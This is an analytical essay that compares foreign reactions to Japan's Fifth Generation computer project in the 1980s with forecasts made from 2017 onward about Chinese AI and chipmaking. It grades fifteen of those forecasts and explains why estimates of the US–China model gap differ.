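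In April 1982, MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to carry out the project. ICOT started with about 40 researchers on loan from computer companies. By the year ending in March 1992 it had 90, and about 500 more people worked for it at other firms, according to *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida 1994). The project cost the Japanese government about 54 billion yen over eleven years, or $417 million as converted in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993).

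### A bet on logic

In logic programming, the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, whereas an ordinary program lists the steps the computer should take. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother without being told how to search. The project adopted the logic language Prolog, which came from research in France and Britain.

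ICOT also bet on parallel processing, in which many processors work on parts of a problem at once. The planners wanted 1,000 processors to make a combined 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences (single steps of deduction) per second. Charts in the US Intelligence Community Staff's memo *Supercomputers* (1983) equate one inference with 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so even the lower target meant at least 10 billion instructions per second.

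The charts also list ten-year targets for applications, including a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary that would do 90% of the work and leave the rest to people. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, quotes a more ambitious promise from the chairman of the project's main committee, that the machines' intelligence would improve "to match that of a human being". Foreigners who expected a great deal from the project were partly relying on what its planners said.

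The work was harder than planned. Prolog could not run many steps at once, so the researchers had to design a new language for their parallel machines. In October 1989 they showed American scientists a computer with 16 processors, about the size of two refrigerators. They also had one with 64, which they said was too heavy to bring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* records that they had built five types of parallel machine by the end of the project, the largest with 512 processors.

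These machines were a technical achievement. A program for proving theorems ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one, and a later version proved some open problems in algebra. ICOT therefore maintains that the project achieved its initial goal. That is fair if the goal was a large parallel machine for logic programs, but the project did not deliver the conversational, human-like computer described in the early announcements. Uchida reports that a committee convened by MITI rated the research highly as science but thought companies could not turn it into products within a few years.

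### How a research project became a threat

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, was a leading developer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists such as doctors and chemists. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) recounts that Feigenbaum spoke at the 1981 conference in Tokyo, praised the project and called for more international collaboration. After returning home, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about the project. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about what they called Japan's computer challenge to the world.

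Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that knowledge was becoming more valuable than raw materials, and that Japan had to dominate computing because it had few natural resources. They saw the project as Japan's attempt to become the world's leading industrial power. They warned that the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society" unless it had a large programme of its own.

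They inferred the purpose of one project from what Japan supposedly needed. But a country can need an industry without having a workable plan to win it. American analysts made a similar leap when they calculated how many missiles Soviet strategy "required".

Garvey objects that the project was basic research with no plans for commercial products, let alone for dominating the world economy. The project's openness supports this view. ICOT published its results, and an American scientist who worked with its researchers told the Los Angeles Times in 1989 that they were "completely open to us". In 1992 the Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners.

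But a project that plans no products can still have a commercial purpose. A chart in the US memo lists preserving Japan's "international competitive capability" among the benefits the Japanese expected. MITI had also hoped companies would pay part of the cost, which suggests it expected them to profit eventually. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that Japan wanted to be strong in computing, but they mistook a distant and uncertain hope for an imminent threat.

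Garvey thinks Feigenbaum used Japan to revive American funding for AI, which had fallen in the 1970s after researchers promised too much. Feigenbaum stood to gain, and later said his book had "a huge influence" in launching a large American programme. He may also have believed what he wrote, since he thought expert systems would transform the economy and the Japanese plan drew on research into them.

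Other observers exaggerated the Fifth Generation by confusing it with a separate eight-year project, also funded by MITI, to build very fast machines for scientific calculation. Those machines would have competed directly with American supercomputers, which already had customers. Gaines complained that much of the press had merged the two projects. Even in 1989, the Los Angeles Times recalled the Fifth Generation as a planned "multibillion-dollar effort" comparable to the American moon landing, although the whole project cost less than half a billion dollars.

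### What McCarthy saw in 1983

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, drafted a review of the book in the autumn of 1983 (McCarthy 1983, *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*). He had created Lisp, the standard language of American AI research, and ICOT had chosen its competitor, Prolog. He still thought the logic machines would work, but he doubted the rest of the plan.

McCarthy studied common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing. The project's goals included common-sense reasoning, so when he visited ICOT he asked who was working on it and was told "no-one". He concluded that the project was unlikely to reach this goal on time, because it needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule, and engineers on three-year loans from computer companies were poorly placed to make them.

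McCarthy also pointed out that 40 people were a tiny part of Japan's computer effort, and objected to the "apocalyptic language" describing the competition as a fight that only one country's industry could survive. He wrote in his notes, "It isn't a struggle to the death." His earlier draft mentions the institute's English-language journal, its open conferences and its welcome to foreign scientists. He needed no secret information for any of this. He had visited the laboratory and asked about one specific goal.

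Joseph Weizenbaum, another American computer scientist, reached a similar view from the history of the field. In a 1983 review described by Garvey, he pointed out that leading American researchers had claimed in 1958 to be close to achieving much the same goals.

McCarthy was less accurate about the engineering. He called building parallel logic machines a "straightforward engineering task", but the hardware was one or two years late by 1989, and the researchers had to replace their first programming language. He did not foresee that ordinary computers would improve so much that few people would want specialized ones. He also described ICOT as "supported by industry and government", but only its staff, not its money, came from both.

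His main prediction was still right, and he made it without underestimating Japan in general. He wrote that Japan led in making cars, that its industry had avoided some American weaknesses, and that its other computer research was very competitive.

### Why the fear was reasonable

Many Americans had recently underestimated Japanese industry. By the early 1980s Japan had taken large shares of the car and consumer electronics markets, and its chip makers were overtaking American companies in memory chips, which store a computer's working data. Intel, an American pioneer of these chips, stopped making them in 1985. MITI had helped Japan's chip makers by bringing several firms together in the late 1970s to improve the design and manufacture of dense chips. Dismissing that programme as another scheme by bureaucrats would have been a serious mistake.

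Gaines wrote in 1984 that people judged the new project in light of Japan's success in cars and semiconductors, which had made the country "credible in its high technology planning". At first sight this is sensible, since the same ministry was backing both efforts and many of the same companies were involved.

Making memory chips and building the Fifth Generation computer were very different tasks. Everyone agreed that a better memory chip held more data, had fewer defects and cost less. The companies already had customers, and each could profit by making the chips well. The Fifth Generation had no agreed product and few obvious buyers, and much of its plan depended on discoveries that had not yet been made. Skill in manufacturing is weak evidence that a country can make such discoveries on schedule.

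MITI's own software projects offered a closer comparison, and their record was poor. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, lists five that began between 1966 and 1976:

| Project | Government or joint funding, billion yen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Common programming language | 2 | Complete failure |
| Software packages | 10 | Very little use |
| Recognising Japanese characters and other patterns | 22 | Several commercial products |
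| Reusable program modules | 3 | Complete failure |
| Automated "software factory" | 7.5 | About 20 separate tools, not widely used |

Only one of the five clearly produced things that people bought, including address-reading machines for the post office. Five cases are too few to give a precise probability of success, but they should have lowered observers' expectations. They were more relevant than Japan's success in cars and memory chips, which observers used as evidence instead.

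Cusumano found that large Japanese firms such as Hitachi and Toshiba managed big software projects very well, and a panel of American experts who reviewed ICOT's work in 1987 praised its "superb software engineering design work". It would therefore also have been wrong to conclude that the Japanese were bad at software. Japan's weakness was in joint projects that tried to set the direction of a changing technology.

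### What limited the project

The companies' reluctance to support the project was an early warning. According to Cusumano, MITI originally proposed about twice the eventual budget because it expected private firms to contribute, but they declined. Eight companies lent researchers at the government's expense, but only Mitsubishi Electric, which built the hardware, seemed enthusiastic.

The firms had good reasons to withhold their money. The research was risky and had no immediate use, and most of it took place in a shared laboratory, so no company could easily use the grants for its own purposes or gain an advantage from the results. An analyst who saw MITI and the computer companies as one united "Japan" would have missed their disagreement over the project, even though the companies showed it by withholding their money.

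ICOT also depended heavily on one approach to AI, logic programming. The 1987 panel thought it was hard to tell how useful logic programming would become, and was concerned that ICOT was neglecting other approaches, including neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. Today's leading AI models are neural networks. The panel did not predict that, but it did identify the risk of committing so early to a single idea.

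The third constraint was competition from ordinary processors. According to Kahaner's summary, the number of components on a chip grew fourfold every three years, or about a hundredfold over a ten-year project. A specially designed computer had to stay ahead of machines that improved at that rate and sold in much larger numbers.

ICOT's programs ran only on its special machines, so in 1993 its researchers released a version of their language for ordinary computers. They measured it at 3.7 million inferences a second on a workstation from the American company DEC. A forecast in Kahaner's summary implies that one processor in the special machines performed roughly 0.2 million a second. On these figures, the ordinary processor was about 18 times as fast as a special one, though the tests may not have been identical.

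Analysts in the early 1980s knew that chips were improving quickly. Gaines expected a glut of chips and argued that Japan wanted easy-to-use computers partly because only consumers could buy so many. He treated cheap, powerful chips as a reason for the project and did not consider that they might make the project's machines unnecessary. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 New York Times report that concluded the technical path had seemed wise in 1982 but no longer matched the industry's direction. Japan's willingness to pursue a long-term plan, usually considered a strength, had become a liability.

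Anyone who judged Japanese AI only by the government's Fifth Generation project would have overestimated it in 1983 and underestimated it ten years later, when the project had ended but Japanese companies were using AI successfully elsewhere. *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, 1993) describes a panel's visits to 19 Japanese sites in 1992, led by Feigenbaum. The Stanford University News Service reports his finding that Japanese firms had made expert systems a routine part of their operations. One company, Sekisui, estimated that it saved about $8 million a year.

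### The money spent in response

In January 1983 the US government had not decided whether to react. A White House committee on supercomputers met that month, but its members disagreed too strongly to reach a consensus. In its memo, the Intelligence Community Staff asked the intelligence agencies for their opinion of Japan's chances of success and the basis for that opinion. According to the memo, there was no strong commitment in Washington to a "concentrated reaction". The CIA prepared an assessment, which remains secret.

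Later that year the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative. A group of American companies had meanwhile formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in Austin, Texas. Britain launched the Alvey programme, and the European Community launched ESPRIT, a programme of joint research in information technology. Garvey and Cusumano give these figures and results:

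| Programme | Reported funding | Work and results by 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | $600 million over 5 years (Cusumano) or $1 billion over 10 (Garvey) | Slow progress towards its targets, except in parallel computers |
| MCC | $70 million a year | Research on software, chips and AI; members disagreed about what to study |
| Alvey | $500 million | About 200 projects with 2,000 researchers |
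| ESPRIT | $1.5 billion over 5 years | More than 200 projects; several computer makers adopted a shared set of software tools |

Even with the lower figure for Strategic Computing, the three government programmes total $2.6 billion, about six times the cost of the Japanese project. They covered more subjects than that project did, so not all of the money was a reaction to Japan. The people who most credited the Fifth Generation with prompting the programmes had reasons to do so. Feigenbaum was promoting a book, and a foreign scientist who called the programmes a "direct consequence" of the project was writing in an *Evaluation Report* on its achievements. The New York Times said more cautiously that the Defense Department had acted "in part" to meet the Japanese challenge.

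Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, calls the episode an arms race that lasted more than a decade. The foreign programmes fit that description better than Japan's. Japan kept the project's total budget at about half of MITI's original proposal, even after other governments had announced much larger sums. It also gave away its results, which a country trying to win a race would be unlikely to do.

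Some of the foreign money was well spent. Strategic Computing advanced parallel computers, and ESPRIT's software tools were used on workstations from companies including Siemens, Olivetti and Sun. Japan gained too, since the project trained hundreds of engineers, and about 30 of its researchers moved to major universities. Nobody can say whether the same money would have achieved more elsewhere. These benefits do not make the original estimate correct, because better computers and trained researchers would have been worth having even if Japan had never started the project.

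MCC is a less encouraging case. McCarthy had welcomed it as a source of industry-funded basic research, but its members did not always send their best people. By 1988 only about 30% of its researchers came from member companies, and the staff had to keep persuading shareholders that their work was worth funding. The American firms were as reluctant as the Japanese firms had been to commit their best resources to shared research.

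The alarm also influenced what researchers worked on. Gaines observed that Western research "quickly reoriented to match the Japanese program", and Cusumano notes that Britain modelled Alvey's objectives on the Fifth Generation. McCarthy had warned against this kind of central planning because nobody could yet tell which research would matter, and he preferred funding proposals from individual scientists. Because foreign governments overestimated Japan's project, they also trusted its choice of technology and spent some of their money on the same uncertain approach, expert systems and machines for processing knowledge.

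## Public forecasts about Chinese AI and chips

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan for leading the world in AI. As with Japan's 1981 computer plan, the targets were public and foreigners had to decide how seriously to take them. JPMorganChase summarises the targets as catching up with the leading countries by 2020, achieving major breakthroughs by 2025 and becoming the main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

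That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, put the timetable more strongly at a security conference, saying that China would have caught up by 2020 and by 2025 would "be better than us". But he also said he assumed the American lead would last five more years and China would then catch up "extremely quickly". Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) reports both statements, though its headline mentions only the first. *Google Exec* (2017), a Military.com report on the same talk, adds the condition that China would pull ahead if America did not change its mindset.

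### Forecasts that China would overtake

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China, argued in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that AI had entered an age of implementation, in which competent engineers with a lot of data would beat a few geniuses (reviewed in Fortune, 2018). China had more than 800 million internet users, who did more of their daily business on phones than Americans did. Lee expected this, along with fierce competition and state support, to give China a decisive advantage.

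Lee's reasoning has held up less well than his conclusion. Today's leading models learn largely from text that developers in any country can collect, and their scarcest input is compute, which China lacks. Lee has also changed his mind about business adoption of AI. In VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment*, he says the United States will clearly lead there because Chinese companies are not used to paying for software subscriptions.

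Nicolas Chaillan, the Pentagon's first chief software officer, made the bleakest forecast. He resigned in 2021 to protest the US military's slow modernisation, and that October he told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that the matter was already settled (Insurance Journal, 2021). Tech Wire Asia (2021) contrasted this with a think-tank report from that January that found the United States still had a substantial lead, though China was closing the gap quickly.

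### Forecasts that it would stay behind

Scepticism was common too. CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) complains that some people in the military and Silicon Valley scoffed at the Chinese plan.

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made the best-argued sceptical case in Foreign Affairs in 2023, replying to people who opposed regulating American AI for fear of helping China. CSET's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* summarises their view that these fears were overblown and that Chinese models relied heavily on American research. They had good evidence. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese system that had impressed journalists because it was ten times the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, was really several models combined. Chinese researchers also told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. They cited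 the supposed bomber and missile gaps of the Cold War as well.

Ding himself had measured a shorter lag. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he says that Chinese laboratories matched GPT-3 about one and a half to two years after its release. They matched GPT-4, released in March 2023, in a little over a year. The article therefore overstated the lag, but it was right that China was not about to surge ahead.

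### What two AGI scenarios expected of China

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting AGI by about 2027. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he rated Chinese models as at best equal to those of second-tier American laboratories. But he thought China could compete once its leaders "woke up" to AGI, because it could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked. He expected China to match American laboratories if they did not improve their security.

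By 2026 Chinese models were close behind, but theft of that kind is not the only explanation. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin points out that Chinese laboratories usually publish their methods in detailed papers, and disputes the claim that most of their progress comes from theft or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Aschenbrenner had also expected openly released models to fade. *Situational Awareness* (2026), another writer's scorecard of the essays, calls this the essays' clearest miss and argues that it weakens their case about China.

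AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes more specific events. In the scenario, the Chinese government is short of compute, so during 2026 it sends all newly made or smuggled AI chips to one enormous site, which comes to hold 10% of the world's AI computing power. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal the best American model, and China stays a few months behind. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project reviewed its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it expected. This result is little evidence about the China forecasts, because China's main part in the scenario begins in 2026.

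### Fifteen forecasts and their outcomes

Forecasting tournaments and the State of AI Report also make forecasts, and theirs are easier to check. The tournaments publish their participants' combined probabilities. The report makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next, and its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists every grade since 2018.

The table covers forecasts made from 2017 to 2025 about how strong Chinese AI or chips would become, or what governments would do about them. It includes widely discussed public statements from both camps, the three State of AI predictions that deal directly with Chinese laboratories or the chip dispute, and three tournament questions with known answers. Whether a forecast came true did not affect its selection. "Too high" means the forecaster expected more of China than happened.

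| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Schmidt, on China's plan | China level with the US | 2020 | Roughly level in early 2025 | Too high, by over four years |
| 2017 | Schmidt, on China's plan | China ahead | 2025 | US narrowly ahead in March 2026 | Too high, narrowly |
| 2017 | Schmidt's own assumption | US leads for five years, then China catches up fast | From 2022 | Large gap in 2023, small by 2026 | About right |
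| 2018 | Lee | Balance tips decisively to China | No date | US narrowly ahead in March 2026 | Too high so far |
| 2018 | State of AI Report | A laboratory in China makes a significant breakthrough | 2019 | Contest wins and a training-speed record | About right, on a generous grade |
| 2018 | State of AI Report | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms enters the trade war | 2019 | Happened by 2022 | Too early, by up to three years |
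| 2021 | Tournament crowd | Chipmaker SMIC earns 12.5% of revenue from its finer chips | End of 2021 | 15.1% | Too low, by 2.6 points |
| 2021 | Chaillan | US has already lost | 2021, lasting 15–20 years | US narrowly ahead in March 2026 | Too high so far |
| 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | China at least two or three years behind, with no surge coming | No date | Lag of little more than a year, then months | Too low, by a year or two |
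| 2024 | Aschenbrenner | China matches US models if security stays poor | A few years | Months behind in 2026 | About right |
| 2024 | Aschenbrenner | China may well outbuild the US in AI data centres | A few years | Far less compute than the US in 2026 | Too high so far |
| 2024 | Tournament crowd | 30% chance of a Chinese model in the top three | October 2025 | Happened in January 2025 | Too low |
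| 2025 | Tournament crowd | 26% chance of a Chinese model outscoring all of OpenAI's | End of March 2025 | Did not happen | About right |
| 2025 | AI 2027 | China concentrates its AI chips at one site | 2026 | No sign of it by December | Too high |
| 2025 | State of AI Report | A Chinese laboratory tops a major leaderboard | 2026 | Kimi K3 led one web-development board in July | About right |

The evidence on how American and Chinese models compared comes mainly from Stanford University's AI Index. According to The Next Web (2026), the best American models led the best Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. In March 2026 the lead was 39 points on Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers. A lead of that size means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg,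 2026) reports the same finding.

Even these outcomes are open to dispute. The Next Web reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* still treats it as an open question whether a Chinese model can reach first place on a major leaderboard. A reader who accepts The Next Web's account might judge Schmidt's 2025 date roughly right.

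Six forecasts overestimated China, three underestimated it, five were about right, and one named the right event but the wrong year. This is weak evidence of a tendency to overestimate, because nine coin tosses would split six to three or more unevenly about half the time. The forecasts are also not independent, since Schmidt made three of them and Aschenbrenner two. Forecasts become famous partly because they are extreme, and a different selection of famous ones could show more underestimates than overestimates.

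How accurate these forecasts look depends as much on when they are checked as on which ones are chosen. In December 2024, the Foreign Affairs article still looked largely right and Schmidt's 2025 date looked foolish. Two months later, the reverse was almost true. A sample like this can show that confident people on both sides made mistakes, but not which side is usually wrong or by how much.

### Huawei's 7-nanometre chip

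In late August 2023, the Chinese company Huawei began selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, while the US commerce secretary was visiting China. American rules had cut Huawei off from the best foreign chip factories in 2020. But engineers who took the phone apart found an advanced processor that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made using a 7-nanometre process. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means more circuitry fits on a chip.

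Many American officials and commentators were surprised because they associated such chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print very fine patterns and which China could not buy. But specialists knew that older machines could make the chips with more steps. *SMIC 7nm-class N+1 Foundry Node Going Live by Q4-2020*, a TechPowerUp article, had reported SMIC's plans three years before the phone appeared.

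In 2022, a year before Huawei's phone went on sale, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, reported finding a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. Its *SMIC's Next Generation Process* explains that 7-nanometre features are possible without EUV, that SMIC had been working on them for a long time, and that its production capacity was probably very limited. Anyone who read this should have expected SMIC to make some advanced chips for an important customer. It was harder to predict how many working chips SMIC could make, and at what cost.

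Tournament forecasters had also slightly underestimated SMIC. In 2021 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked what share of the company's revenue would come from chips of 28 nanometres or smaller. The crowd's central forecast for the second half of the year was 12.47%. The initiative recorded the result as 15.11%, well within the crowd's range of about 5 to 24%. The question covered much older technology than the phone chip, but forecasters could check the answer in SMIC's accounts.

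Some commentators then overreacted. Two weeks after the phone went on sale, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". The chip showed that the controls had not stopped SMIC from reaching 7 nanometres, but not that China could make enough AI chips to replace Nvidia's. Cold War analysts made a similar mistake after the Soviet missile test of August 1957.

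Aschenbrenner also thought 7 nanometres was "enough". He estimated that a Huawei AI chip cost about $17,000 and had roughly a third of the performance of an Nvidia H100, which sold for $20,000 to $25,000. The same computing power would therefore cost China two to two and a half times as much, which a determined government could afford. But the optimistic case left out how many of these chips China could produce, and he admitted in the same passage that nobody knew.

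Quantity has mattered more than price so far. Epoch AI estimates that China has only about a tenth of new AI compute, even counting Chinese-made chips. In May 2026, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* still treated it as uncertain whether larger factories and better ways of packaging chips together could make up for the restrictions. The Washington Examiner's *China is not catching US in chip race anytime soon* notes that TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, had meanwhile moved on to 2 nanometres.

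### DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, on 20 January 2025 and published its weights. Three days later R1 ranked third overall on the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.

On 7 October, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) began asking whether any Chinese model would reach the top three within twelve months. The 88 participants' final combined forecast was 30%, and a Chinese model reached the top three in less than four months. One result cannot prove that 30% was a bad estimate, but the crowd seems to have missed an early clue. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on 20 November. A forecaster's page from about two days later, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024), gives the crowd's forecast as 24%, four points lower than at the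 end of October.

Another public clue came in late December, when DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a technical report that described the training in detail. The State of AI Report had also predicted in October, without naming a country, that an openly available model would beat o1 on a range of reasoning tests within a year, and it later counted R1 as fulfilling that prediction. People who followed Chinese developers closely had reason to watch DeepSeek, but Graylin says that neither the American nor the Chinese government had any significant idea of its innovations before January 2025. If so, analysts who searched for a secret state programme would have missed DeepSeek's progress, although the company was publishing its work.

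The reaction to DeepSeek went further than the evidence justified, mainly on cost. DeepSeek's report on V3 put the computing cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. Many commentators treated this as the price of building a leading model, although the report had stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, partly because investors feared that AI companies would now need far fewer of its chips. American companies kept buying chips, and JPMorganChase puts their AI spending for 2025 at $490 billion.

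The excitement about the model itself was closer to the truth. The Next Web reports that R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. By 12 March, however, forecasters no longer treated further Chinese gains as certain. Metaculus (2025) asked whether a Chinese model would outscore every OpenAI model at the end of that month. The 32 people who answered gave a combined probability of 26%, and no Chinese model did so. Those who had concluded in January that China was about to take the lead would have given a much higher probability.

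### Models, chips and governments

Forecasts about models mostly went wrong on timing, because the lag kept changing. Chinese developers needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, a little over a year to match GPT-4 and about four months to match o1. An analyst who assumed the last measured lag would hold would have expected them to take longer than they did each time. Three models are not enough to establish a trend, and o1 may have been unusually easy to match once people knew that such a model was possible. But it was a mistake to assume that China would always be two years behind.

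People confused whether China could make an advanced chip with how many it could make. The Huawei phone surprised them because they had been too pessimistic about whether China could make such a chip, and they then reacted with too much optimism about the quantity. Factories take years to build and equip, so chip output changes more slowly than the ranking of models. Analysts should therefore be able to forecast output further ahead, if they can get reliable figures.

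Forecasts about governments are harder to grade because so many are conditional. Aschenbrenner's depend on Chinese leaders "waking up" to AGI, but he gives no date for this, and whether they want AGI at all has to be studied through documents and interviews. AI 2027 did set a date. The single site it described would have needed almost all of China's share of the world's AI compute, but with a few weeks of 2026 left, dozens of Chinese developers were still competing with one another. Traders had thought such central control unlikely, and in Manifold's prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* they put the chance that the Chinese Communist Party would nationalise AI research at 9%.

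The State of AI Report's record weakly supports the idea that governments are the hardest to predict. For predictions made from 2018 to 2024, State of AI Report (2026) gives accuracy rates of 63% for research, 44% for hardware and 38% for geopolitics, counting a partly correct prediction as half. The geopolitics figure covers only four predictions, and the only fully correct one, that a Chinese laboratory would make a breakthrough, was really about research.

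China's policy on imported chips would have surprised anyone who expected its government to put the AI race above everything else. Graylin reports that after the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it. Remarks by the US commerce secretary in 2026 suggested that Nvidia had not yet sold any there. The Chinese government may have wanted to protect its own chipmakers, even if that slowed its AI developers.

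## Measuring what Chinese developers can do

Forecasts about Chinese AI are hard to grade partly because people still disagree about how far behind Chinese developers are. China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the capability gap (how far one developer's best models trail another's) at 3% in October 2026, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Epoch AI measures the gap in time and found Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In late November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the gap could reach nine months.

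Two government bodies also test Chinese models: the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from June. The Decoder reports AISI's estimate, which is for open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese.

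| Who | Gap | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | 3% | Best American and Chinese scores on one benchmark |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Time since the leading American model had the same score |
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and an American model of equal ability |
| CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months | GLM-5.2 and an American model of equal ability |
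| AISI, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | Open-weight models and closed ones |
| Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, October 2026 | 2 to 3 months | A personal judgment |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Up to 9 months | A warning about the future |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because most of the measurements in months fall between four and eight, and the 3% is not a length of time. A lead of four to eight months would give a developer time to run three more months of safety tests, at least as far as Chinese rivals are concerned.

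### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Dividing by that rate turns a difference in points into time, so a 7-point gap is

7 ÷ 14 = 0.5 years, or six months.

Epoch AI calculates its seven-month average differently. For each day, its researchers take the best Chinese model and find the last date on which the leading American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July 2026. The American leader was last at about that level on 5 March, just before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag was 4.4 months. Kimi K3 was also 5.2 points behind the best American model, Claude Fable 5, which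 at 14 points a year is also a lag of 4.4 months.

The two methods don't always agree so well. On 24 April 2026 the best Chinese model on the index was Kimi K2.6, at 151.0. American models had passed that level in November, which gives a lag of about five months. But GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released the day before, was 10.7 points ahead, or about nine months of progress at the usual rate. The two estimates differ because the best American score had climbed much faster than usual that winter. Epoch AI reports a similar difference for open-weight models since January 2026. They have been four months behind on average by date, but 8 points behind, which would normally take seven months to gain.

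Both methods are valid. Dates are better for estimating how soon a rival will match the leader's current capabilities if it keeps up its recent pace, while points are better for judging how much more the leader can do now.

Even a lag measured by dates depends on which American model the analyst picks. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American model's exactly. Analysts can compare it with the American model scoring just above it, which makes the gap look shorter, use the one just below it, which makes the gap look longer, or fit a smooth line. For Kimi K3, these methods give lags of 4.4, 5.3 and about 5.1 months, respectively.

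Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated a much smaller gap for the same model. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* cites his report, "China has caught up in frontier AI", and puts the gap at a couple of weeks. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had released Fable 5 five weeks earlier, so the choice of index changed the estimated gap from more than four months to about one month.

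The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. It is shortest on the day a new Chinese model appears, then grows by a day every day until the next one. With no better Chinese model on Epoch AI's list, the lag grew from 4.4 months at Kimi K3's release to 5.3 months by 13 August. Commentators usually write about the lag just after a strong release, when it is near its shortest.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, or about two months in either direction. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in, so the measured gaps can change. Its page on the two countries gives four months as the smallest gap since 2023, but the same rule applied to the scores it published in September 2026 would put DeepSeek's R1 only about five weeks behind when it appeared in January 2025.

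### How a large gap becomes 3%

Bloomberg Intelligence used LiveBench, a benchmark that grades models on questions, puzzles and tasks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score, which rounds to 3%.

By the same scores, DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 versus 16.6). Neither percentage shows how long DeepSeek would need to catch up, because that depends on how hard the remaining questions are, and the last few are often the hardest.

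CAISI's method shows that a nearly solved test can obscure large differences in ability between models. Its analysts estimate each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty, as if the models were students answering exam questions. On their scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point lead that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds.

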